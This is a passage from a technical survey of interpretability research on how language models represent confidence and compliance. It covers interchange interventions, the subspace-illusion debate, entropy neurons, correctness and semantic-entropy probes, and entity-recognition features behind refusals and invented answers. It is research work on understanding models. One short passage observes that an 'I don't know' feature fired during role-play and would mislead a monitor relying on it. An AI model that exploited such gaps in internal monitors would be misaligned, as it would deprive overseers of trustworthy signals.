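The second swap is the best evidence that the variable is confidence, because the two prompts require different numbers for the same level of confidence. If the first swap fails, these features do not control the report, although the model could still hold confidence elsewhere. The fourth tests the arrows in the causal model. If it fails, the features may still contribute to the report, but the simple chain is incomplete. Kumaran and colleagues have tried swapping confidence between runs of a real model.

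For compliance, the researcher has to decide whether the variable is the instruction or the model's success in following it. Copying a word limit from a "fewer than 100 words" run into a "fewer than 20 words" run tests the instruction. To test the model's success, both runs should contain the same instruction, with one response that satisfied it and one that didn't. In both cases, the researcher compares how often responses pass a verifier with and without the swap.

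### The subspace illusion

A swap can produce the predicted output even if the model does not normally use the swapped direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network small enough to check by hand. It converts a number x into three hidden units, then combines them:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could have an effect but is 0 in every unpatched run. Patching a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5, along the direction halfway between the first and second units, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third unit's value with its value from the x = 5 run would give the same output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. Instead, it uses the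 difference in the first unit between the two runs to change the second unit, which changes the output.

The team found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. They used DAS to search the MLP block in layer 8 for a direction encoding which name came first, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that block. Patching along that direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 47%, while patching the entire block increased it by 8%. When the team removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

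The same correction had much less effect on the result for a direction in the residual stream, which reduced the logit difference by 141% before the correction and 128% after it. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average. MLP blocks are more prone to the problem because so many of their internal directions have no effect on the output. In GPT-2 small, the block's 3,072 neurons feed into 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect.

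Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose team includes developers of DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same correction to the toy network's third unit, which clearly carries the signal. When they remove the part of the unit's direction that the output weights cancel, patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right direction.

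This figure holds only if the remainder is left shorter than a unit vector. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula for a patch requires, gives the full 5. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test still doesn't distinguish the two in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in this example are artificial, because rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that in their real examples, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

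Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP directions changed GPT-2's choice of name at most 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference, since several components can share a signal without any one being strong enough to change the choice. The two groups disagree about what the MLP direction represents, but neither gives a good reason to think this block normally supplies the order of the names. A search for a confidence direction could produce the same kind of result, so researchers should report the effect of patching the whole component alongside that of patching the direction.

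### How much freedom to give the alignment map

The definition of causal abstraction allows φ to be any invertible function, however complicated. Sutter and colleagues prove that with this much freedom, any causal model that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- There are countably many possible inputs, as is the case for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
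- Some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right output on the task.

Because each activation identifies its input, φ can act as a lookup table, arranging the features so that every swap yields an activation that makes the network produce the required output. The agreement then comes from φ and is not evidence of how the network solved the task.

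In practice, φ is another neural network that learns the arrangement from examples. Sutter and colleagues tried this with Pythia, a family of small language models, using a causal model of the name task in which one variable records the order of the names. With a nonlinear φ, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights and 31 million to 410 million parameters. The same procedure might therefore "find" a confidence variable in a model that has never learned to report confidence.

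Restricting φ makes the claim more informative. A rotation cannot act as a lookup table for individual inputs, so a high score depends more on how the network arranges information. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps on the 410-million-parameter model, interchange accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only at the end. With the eight-layer nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect throughout.

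The restriction relies on the assumption that networks encode variables linearly, which is not always true, so a search limited to linear maps may miss a variable encoded in some other way. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear assumption because of their results, but say they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

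A confidence map should also work on questions about subjects it was not fitted to. The nonlinear maps worked on unseen sentences but failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. Another check is to repeat the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search succeeds there, its success on the trained model is poor evidence of a learned variable.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

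A related problem in circuit discovery is that several circuits may explain a behaviour equally well. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could choose the right name with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common, and both chose the right name every time.

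They then found 20 such circuits, and the part shared by all of them kept shrinking as the number grew. One circuit had just three connections, and none was essential, because for each one the search could find another good circuit that didn't use it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the same task coexist in normal operation. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that many circuits can do the task. When they removed only the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though more than 90% of the second circuit remained. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it works only when most of the model is switched off. In both cases, good performance in isolation doesn't show that the full model relies on the circuit.

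Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a circuit as one mechanism when it combines several. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two unrelated tasks in one dataset: addition and remembering which object was in which box. They scored circuits by faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

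| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and boxes circuits both contained 28% of the mixed circuit's connections, while 15% appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit. A researcher who saw only the last row might still conclude that the two tasks share a mechanism.

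They then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences naming two people or three. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each variant's circuit also work on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. Instructions vary far more than this, so a faithful "instruction-following circuit" could easily be a collection of separate circuits.

### Which methods find circuits and variables best

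*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) compares methods on the same models and tasks. Mueller and colleagues used four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and choosing between names, all with short answers that are easy to score.

For circuits, Mueller and colleagues measured the gap between each circuit's faithfulness and a perfect score of 1, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. Random circuits had gaps of about 0.7. The best method overall was a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts, with gaps from 0.00 to 0.22. Patching every connection exactly sometimes did worse than this gradient method, with a gap of 0.49 against 0.03 on the name task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Mueller and colleagues suggest this happened because exact patching is so slow that they ran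 it on too few examples, and because testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects.

They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could score methods on finding the right connections. Exact patching had an AUROC of 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. The method that did best overall scored 0.71, and a closely related method scored 0.81. Reproducing a model's behaviour is therefore somewhat different from recovering the connections it uses, and only the first can be measured in an ordinary model.

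DAS was the most consistent method for variables. The table shows interchange accuracy for the position of the correct option in a simple multiple-choice question and for the carry in addition. Each cell gives the average across layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Features used for the swap | Option position, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 79% (96%) | 52% (66%) |
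| Selected neurons | 56% (76%) | 52% (64%) |
| Selected principal components | 55% (74%) | 47% (61%) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 48% (57%) | 41% (60%) |
| The whole activation | 43% (69%) | 35% (46%) |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the causal model's outputs. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than ordinary neurons, although researchers train autoencoders to find better units. The poor results for the carry may mean that the models add numbers in some other way or that they encode the carry nonlinearly, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two.

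Before testing variables, Mueller and colleagues removed every example that the model got wrong. This makes sense for studying how a model succeeds at addition, but a study of confidence needs the errors, because a variable that tracks confidence should behave differently on right and wrong answers, at least on average. So *MIB* offers no evidence about which method would best find such a variable.

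### Checks for a claim about confidence or compliance

The first two checks below apply to any claim that a signal exists, the next three to claims about its effects, and the rest to claims that it is a variable in the model's computation.

- Choose one definition of confidence or compliance before looking for a signal, and label the data by it.
- Compare the probe with a control task and with a classifier that sees only surface cues, then test it on new subjects and new wordings. The test set should include wrong answers or failed responses.
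- Intervene with activations from real runs where possible. Report the effect of a random direction of the same size, and of patching the whole component.
- Show the spread of effects across prompts as well as the average.
- Confirm that the text remains usable and that unrelated outputs stay the same. A change to confidence should not alter the answer, and a change to a word limit should not alter the language of the reply.
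- Write down the causal model, including the paths it rules out, and choose swaps for which rival variables predict different outputs. For stated confidence, reverse the scale.
- Keep the alignment map simple, fit it on one set of subjects and test it on another, and repeat the search on a model with random weights.
- Find circuits separately for different kinds of question or instruction, and test each on the others. Search again with a penalty for reusing the same connections before calling any circuit *the* mechanism.

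## Neurons that sharpen or flatten next-token predictions

Researchers have traced one part of a model's confidence to individual neurons. Most of these neurons are in the last layer, where they change how the model spreads probability over the next token, usually without changing which token ranks first. The standard measure of that spread is entropy, summed here over every token t in the vocabulary:

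H = −Σₜ pₜ · log pₜ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has an equal share. Low entropy means the model is confident about the next token, which is narrower than confidence in an answer.

### How an entropy neuron works

An entropy neuron has large output weights, so it can add a long vector to the residual stream. That vector lies almost entirely in directions that the unembedding turns into tiny logits, and adding it hardly changes the logits directly. Its main effect comes through the final layer normalisation:

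1. The neuron activates and adds its vector, which makes the residual vector longer.
2. Layer normalisation divides the residual vector by its standard deviation, which has grown with the length.
3. The parts of the residual vector that produce the logits are no larger than before, so dividing by a larger number shrinks them.
4. All the logits shrink by the same factor, and the softmax turns them into flatter probabilities.

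Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the neuron doubles the standard deviation.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Second | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 |

The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 (using natural logarithms). Doubling the temperature, a sampling setting that divides every logit by a chosen number, has the same effect. The match is only approximate in models whose normalisation includes a learned shift, because the shift adds a fixed amount to each logit after the division.

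The weights have to be large because a small vector perpendicular to the residual vector barely lengthens it. The two lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so adding a perpendicular vector one fifth as long as the residual vector lengthens it by only 2%, and doubling the length takes a vector about 1.7 times as long. The neuron changes the length more if the residual vector already has a component in the same direction. A neuron whose output vector points against that component can shorten the residual vector and sharpen the prediction.

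### Discovery in GPT-2

Training penalises large weights, so it is odd for a neuron to have them but seem to do nothing to the logits. Katz and Belinkov noticed such neurons in GPT-2 in 2023 and speculated that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found them independently in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* and named them entropy neurons. Their main example, in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model, had the 15th largest weights in the model, and its effect varied less across the logits than any other neuron's. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a nearly uniform effect barely changes them.

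The team fixed this neuron's activation at increasingly high values. The standard deviation in the final normalisation rose steeply and the entropy rose with it, while the rank of the true next token barely changed. They also found a neuron one layer earlier with a nearly opposite output vector (cosine similarity −0.89). Raising that neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

These activations were artificial, and Gurnee and colleagues caution that a model may not use the neurons this way on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation even lowered the entropy.

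### Freezing the normalisation

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism on ordinary web text. They studied seven models: GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Their measure was the loss, which is −log p for the token that actually comes next. They replaced one neuron's activation with its average and recorded two effects:

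total effect = average of |normal loss − loss after ablation|

direct effect = the same average, with the normalisation's divisor frozen at its value from the normal run

The proportion 1 − direct/total then estimates how much of the neuron's effect depends on the normalisation. In GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects were about the same for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total, in some cases only a small fraction of it. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Neurons therefore fit the label "entropy neuron" to different degrees, and in the Pythia and Gemma models most of their effect comes from changing particular logits directly.

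Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream by how strongly the unembedding turns them into logits. The strength falls sharply to almost zero at around the 755th, leaving about a dozen directions that they call an effective null space. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space, where a random vector would have only about an eighth of its length.

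Dropout, a training technique that randomly zeroes activations, may help create this space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, and the one trained with dropout had weaker directions at the bottom of the ranking. They infer that entropy neurons are more common in models trained with dropout, but they compared only the two models' unembeddings, not their neurons.

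### Hedging against confident mistakes

Flattening a prediction raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it much more when the model is confidently wrong. In the three-token example, flattening raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if the first token is correct and lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if the third is correct. If the third token is correct whenever the first is wrong, flattening lowers the average loss as long as the first token is correct less than about 87% of the time.

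One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small fits this pattern. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average, loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted well and rose on confident errors. In one passage, the neuron activated at the token "Mes", after which GPT-2 wrongly predicted "otherapy". The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had similar effects.

Repeated text can lead to such errors. When a sequence of tokens recurs, induction heads find the earlier copy and raise the logit of the token that came next. That token is usually right, but a passage that mentions "Mr. Smith" may later mention "Mr. Jones". To study this, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated immediately. The model's entropy and loss both dropped sharply during the second copy, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

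They then capped each neuron's activation during the second copy at its average during the first. For the neuron in the "Mes" example, this lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so the model would have been far more confident without the neuron's increased activation. Capping two of the others slightly raised the entropy, so not every neuron in the group flattens predictions in this setting. In natural text containing a repeated six-token phrase, the largest reduction was about 20%, so the 70% figure is a better measure of what the neuron can do than of its usual influence.

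The induction heads help activate this neuron. Stolfo and colleagues switched heads off by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text, where heads tend to attend when inactive. Switching off one induction head substantially reduced the neuron's activation, and switching off that head and two others brought it close to its level in the first copy.

### Token frequency neurons

A model that knew nothing about the context could do no better than predict each token at its overall frequency in the training text. Token frequency neurons move the prediction towards or away from this default. They add an amount to each logit that depends on fₜ, the token's frequency:

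new logit = old logit + a · log fₜ

After the softmax, this is equivalent to multiplying each probability by fₜ to the power a and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If one token is 100 times as common as another and a = 0.1, its odds against the rarer token rise by a factor of 100^0.1, or about 1.6. This can change which token ranks first, unlike a uniform rescaling.

Stolfo and colleagues discovered these neurons in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so they could count the tokens. They measured how far the model's predictions were from the frequency distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

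D = Σₜ fₜ · log(fₜ / pₜ)

D tended to be smaller when the model's entropy was higher, which fits the idea that the model falls back on a default when it is uncertain. To find the neurons responsible, they ablated each last-layer neuron twice, the second time holding the logits' component along the frequency direction constant. For some neurons, holding it constant removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, although in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a much larger effect on D.

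Unexpectedly, one of the Pythia 410M neurons moves predictions towards the frequency distribution by suppressing common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues explain that this happens because the model predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. On ordinary text, this neuron raises the entropy. On repeated text, undoing the change in its activation raised the entropy, so there the neuron was making predictions sharper. One possible reason is that the token to be copied is often rarer than the competing tokens, so suppressing common tokens favours it.

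Other late neurons adjust narrower groups of tokens. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that lower the logits of all years, yet activate much more often when the next token is a year. They suggest that these neurons and others that promote years together produce a better-calibrated estimate.

### Later tests

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism by removing its key step, replacing the divisor in every layer normalisation of GPT-2 models with a constant and briefly retraining the models in the process. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on the version without normalisation. This result is close to guaranteed, because a vector in the null space can't affect the logits if the divisor is fixed.

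The change in the model's confidence is more informative. Average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error rose to 0.034 from about 0.019 (the paper prints 0.0019, which is outside its own confidence interval). The model had become overconfident, as one would expect if it had relied on these neurons to flatten its predictions. Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large for the neurons to be the only cause, since removing the normalisation also disturbs the attention and MLP blocks. The neurons also became less effective in a comparison model retrained with its normalisation intact.

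The same mechanism appears in sparse autoencoder features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined features from one of the last layers of Gemma 2 2B. Only 0.4% of the features were noticeably aligned with the ten directions that least affect the logits, but these made up 40% of the features active on more than a tenth of tokens. Two of them point in opposite directions, and their combined activation closely tracked the model's entropy. Ablating the pair lowered the entropy, but much less when the normalisation was frozen. Some other features aligned with the same ten directions had almost no effect on entropy, so writing into this null space is not enough for a feature to control confidence.

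In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons influence whether a model answers from the context or from stored knowledge. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", where "Italy" follows the context and "France" follows what the model learned in training. In Phi-1.5, they ablated 12 entropy neurons and compared the effect with that of ablating random sets of 12 neurons.

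| Original answer in Phi-1.5 | Switched to the context's answer after ablating entropy neurons | After ablating random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| From stored knowledge | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. The direction of the shift supports this, but over 99% of the answers based on stored knowledge did not change. The total number of switches in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2 was at about the 99th percentile of the random sets. The evidence is weaker for Mistral-7B (91st percentile) and Pythia-1.4B (between the 92nd and 93rd).

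Flattening alone also can't explain the switches, because the experiment always took the model's top token, and shrinking all the logits by the same factor never changes which token ranks first. The neurons' small direct effects on particular logits, or the learned shift in the normalisation, must have changed the ranking. The team also dropped the requirement for large weights, because neurons in Llama-3-8B that met their other criteria often had smaller weights than average. Their "entropy neurons" may therefore not all work as described above.

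Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, often changes how confident a model is. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for entropy neurons in base and post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found mostly the same neurons in both versions, with very similar weights, and concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. But they compared only the neurons' output weights and the unembedding. Post-training could change earlier layers so that the same neurons activate more or less strongly. Testing that would require recording the activations and ablating the neurons in both versions.

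### Confidence in a token and confidence in an answer

An entropy neuron changes token probabilities, and a model can be uncertain about the next token while being confident in the answer. For example, when a model asked who wrote *Emma* is choosing between "Jane Austen" and "Austen", flattening the prediction lowers the log-probability of "Jane Austen" without making the model less confident that Austen wrote it.

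The neuron also doesn't need any information about whether a particular answer is right. In the repeated-text experiment, it responded to the model's copying. If the model tended to be overconfident when copying, that would be enough for training to produce this response. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of confidence and use entropy and distance from the frequency distribution as proxies. They leave question answering to future work.

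A neuron can improve calibration without information about whether the model's answer is correct. If it shrinks the logits by the same factor on every yes/no question, the model may become less overconfident, but its AUROC stays the same. To improve discrimination, the neuron would have to flatten the model's predictions more when its answer is wrong than when it is right, so it would need a signal related to correctness from earlier layers.

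Training on next tokens may still produce calibration at the level of whole answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups a model's possible answers by meaning and considers the probability of each group. It predicts that a base model will be calibrated over these groups on familiar kinds of question if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The argument is partly heuristic. Because it relies on the standard next-token loss, it does not guarantee calibration after reinforcement learning, which could be one reason post-training changes calibration even when the entropy neurons stay the same.

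These neurons are less directly connected to stated confidence than to next-token probabilities. The output of a last-layer neuron goes only to the final normalisation and the unembedding at its own token position. When the model later writes "90%", its attention heads can read earlier layers' activations from the answer's position, but not what the last layer's neurons added there. An entropy neuron that was active during the answer can therefore influence the later report only by changing which answer tokens were picked. If decoding always picks the top token and the neuron leaves the ranking unchanged, it has no influence. The model could still use the earlier signals that activated the neuron to work out a stated confidence, but ablating the neuron does not test whether it does.

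## Internal signals that an answer is known or correct

Entropy neurons can flatten a model's output distribution, but ranking right answers above wrong ones requires a signal related to correctness. Researchers have found activations that predict errors fairly well, but it is much less clear what those activations represent.

### Training a model to predict its own knowledge

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Unlike P(True), which evaluates a proposed answer, P(IK) is predicted from the question alone. For each trivia question, the team sampled 30 answers and used the fraction that were correct as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of 67%. An extra output head made the prediction from the activation at the question's last token.

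The table shows the AUROC of a 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
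| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ranking of questions transferred to arithmetic much better than the probabilities did. On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia had a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.042 for the version trained on all four tasks (lower is better). The trivia-trained version was mostly underconfident on unfamiliar tasks.

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, not only to facts stored in the model. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the team put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

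A high P(IK) target does not always mean that the model knows the answer. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks numbers at random, an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans. They also fine-tuned the whole model along with the new head, so training may have created a computation that the original model lacked.

### Building a correctness probe

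A probe on frozen activations avoids the fine-tuning problem, but the researcher has to choose a token, a layer and a label. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of four Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then used validation questions to choose the best layer for each token. Middle and later layers usually worked best. The models answered questions from ten datasets in free text. The team labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, and excluded refusals.

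Earlier work mostly probed the last token of the prompt or the response. Orgad and colleagues also probed the exact answer tokens, the tokens that, if replaced, would change whether the answer is right. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". A second language model located the exact answer tokens in each response. The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned models.

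| Method | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the exact answer. But the gain from probing was uneven. For Llama 3 on trivia, the best probe scored only 0.04 higher than a measure that needs no training.

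The largest gain was on WinoBias, which asks whom a pronoun refers to in sentences that either fit gender stereotypes about jobs or go against them. The probe scored at least 0.92 in both models, while logit-based scores never exceeded 0.61. But if a model makes most of its mistakes on sentences that go against the stereotype, a probe can predict mistakes by recognising those sentences. The probes also scored 0.80 or more before the model had begun to answer, which fits this explanation. A classifier trained only on the question text would help test it.

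*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) used similar probes on 12 models. It took activations from either the attention or the MLP blocks, at the last token of the whole answer, the last token of the exact answer, or the token just before the exact answer. The trends were consistent across these choices.

Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between tasks. Most scored above 0.5 on datasets they had not trained on, but this is weak evidence of transfer. The team used the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, to allow for signals that reverse between tasks, so even a useless probe could not score below 0.5. After they subtracted the result of the best logit-based method, little transfer remained except between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals for truth. The results fit that account, although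 poor transfer alone does not rule out a general signal.

They also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained separate probes on the model's activations to recognise different patterns of error. The probes were much better at detecting questions on which the model gave many different answers (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90) than questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

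### Probes for semantic entropy

If activations mainly reveal how much a model's answers would vary, a researcher can train a probe to predict that variation directly. Semantic entropy measures it by applying the entropy formula to the meanings of sampled answers instead of to tokens, with each meaning's share of the samples as its probability. If nine of ten answers name Jane Austen in different phrasings and one names Charlotte Brontë, the semantic entropy is 0.33. If the ten answers name ten different authors, it is 2.30.

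Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to group answers that implied each other. They divided the resulting entropy scores into high and low classes, using the cut-off that minimized variation within the classes. They then trained a linear probe to predict the class from a single activation, taken either at the last token of the question or near the end of one answer. Training the probe doesn't require reference answers, and once trained it can be used without further sampling.

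Kossen and colleagues report that semantic entropy probes transfer to new datasets better than probes trained on correctness, although they detect errors less well than methods that sample about ten answers each time. They argue that semantic entropy should be easier to decode because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. Their four datasets contain only factual questions, so the tasks are more alike than trivia and maths.

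Even a perfect probe of this kind would miss consistent mistakes, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital in nearly every sample.

### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal that arises earlier, when a model reads the name of the person or thing in a question. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

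They then ran a sparse autoencoder on the activation at the last token of each name and scored every feature:

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

Reversing the subtraction gives the score for an unknown-entity feature. To find general features, the team ranked them by their lowest score across the four entity types. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often, as expected.

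These features also affect behaviour. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Adding it could also make the model refuse questions about a famous player. The added vector was about twice as long as the usual activation, well outside the normal range, although the researchers used random features at the same strength as a baseline. Refusals fell sharply when they instead altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction. This test is more convincing because it doesn't add an unusually large vector. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

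The features also influence whether the model retrieves facts. Certain attention heads in later layers carry information from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more strongly to known names. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention, even for known names, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. An unfamiliar name can therefore make the model more likely to refuse and less able to recall facts.

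But a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it. In "The film 12 Angry Men was directed by", the activation at the name is the same whichever fact the prompt requests afterwards, because a transformer's attention heads cannot attend to later tokens. A feature there can indicate that the model is likely to know things about the film, but not whether it can recall the director.

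Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched the chat models for a second kind of feature, at a token between the question and the answer. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was active on phrases about undisclosed or undecided matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

### How a familiar name can lead to an invention

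Anthropic's Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model released in October 2024. They report signs of "primitive 'metacognitive' circuits" that track how far the model's knowledge extends. For questions about people, the circuit works roughly as follows:

1. Features for "can't answer" are active by default, so the model tends to decline.
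2. A familiar name such as "Michael Jordan" activates known-entity features.
3. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

The circuit works well if the model can recall the requested fact whenever it recognises the name, but it can fail otherwise. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the information to answer.

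If a user asks for the title of one of Karpathy's papers and the model cannot recall one, it still has to pick a next token. Titles of well-known papers in his field are likely candidates, so the model may name a real paper by someone else. The answer will sound confident because the features that would have led to "I'm not sure" are suppressed. The reader sees only the chosen words and not the token probabilities, which may be quite flat.

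Ferrando and colleagues produced this failure deliberately. Gemma at first declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it invented facts about him after the team strengthened the known-entity feature.

The two models may decide when to refuse in different ways. In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but removing the unknown-entity direction reduced them a lot. This fits better with a model that refuses when it detects an unfamiliar name than with one that refuses unless it detects a familiar one. The methods also differ. An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it could not reveal a feature that works by changing attention, as the features in Gemma do.

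Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes. They tested the proposed mechanisms by changing features in the original model, so the circuit is not just a property of the simplified replacement. But their results don't show that every refusal or invented answer works this way.

Such features can also respond to things other than knowledge. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an "I don't know" feature that became more active when a Claude model played a child, even though the model could answer the question by default. A monitor that used this feature to detect missing knowledge would have wrongly flagged the question as one the model couldn't answer.

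### Does confidence come from the answering process?

A model's confidence signal might come from the components that produce its answer or from separate ones. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the first possibility, which they call the shared circuits hypothesis, on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They trained P(IK) probes on frozen activations, using 32 sampled answers per question, then intervened in the models and compared the effects on accuracy and on the probes' output.

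In one experiment, they set the embeddings of the question's subject to zero and restored one activation at a time from a normal run. With m for the probability of the correct first token and p for the probe's confidence, they predicted

(m restored − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted) = (p restored − p corrupted) / (p clean − p corrupted)

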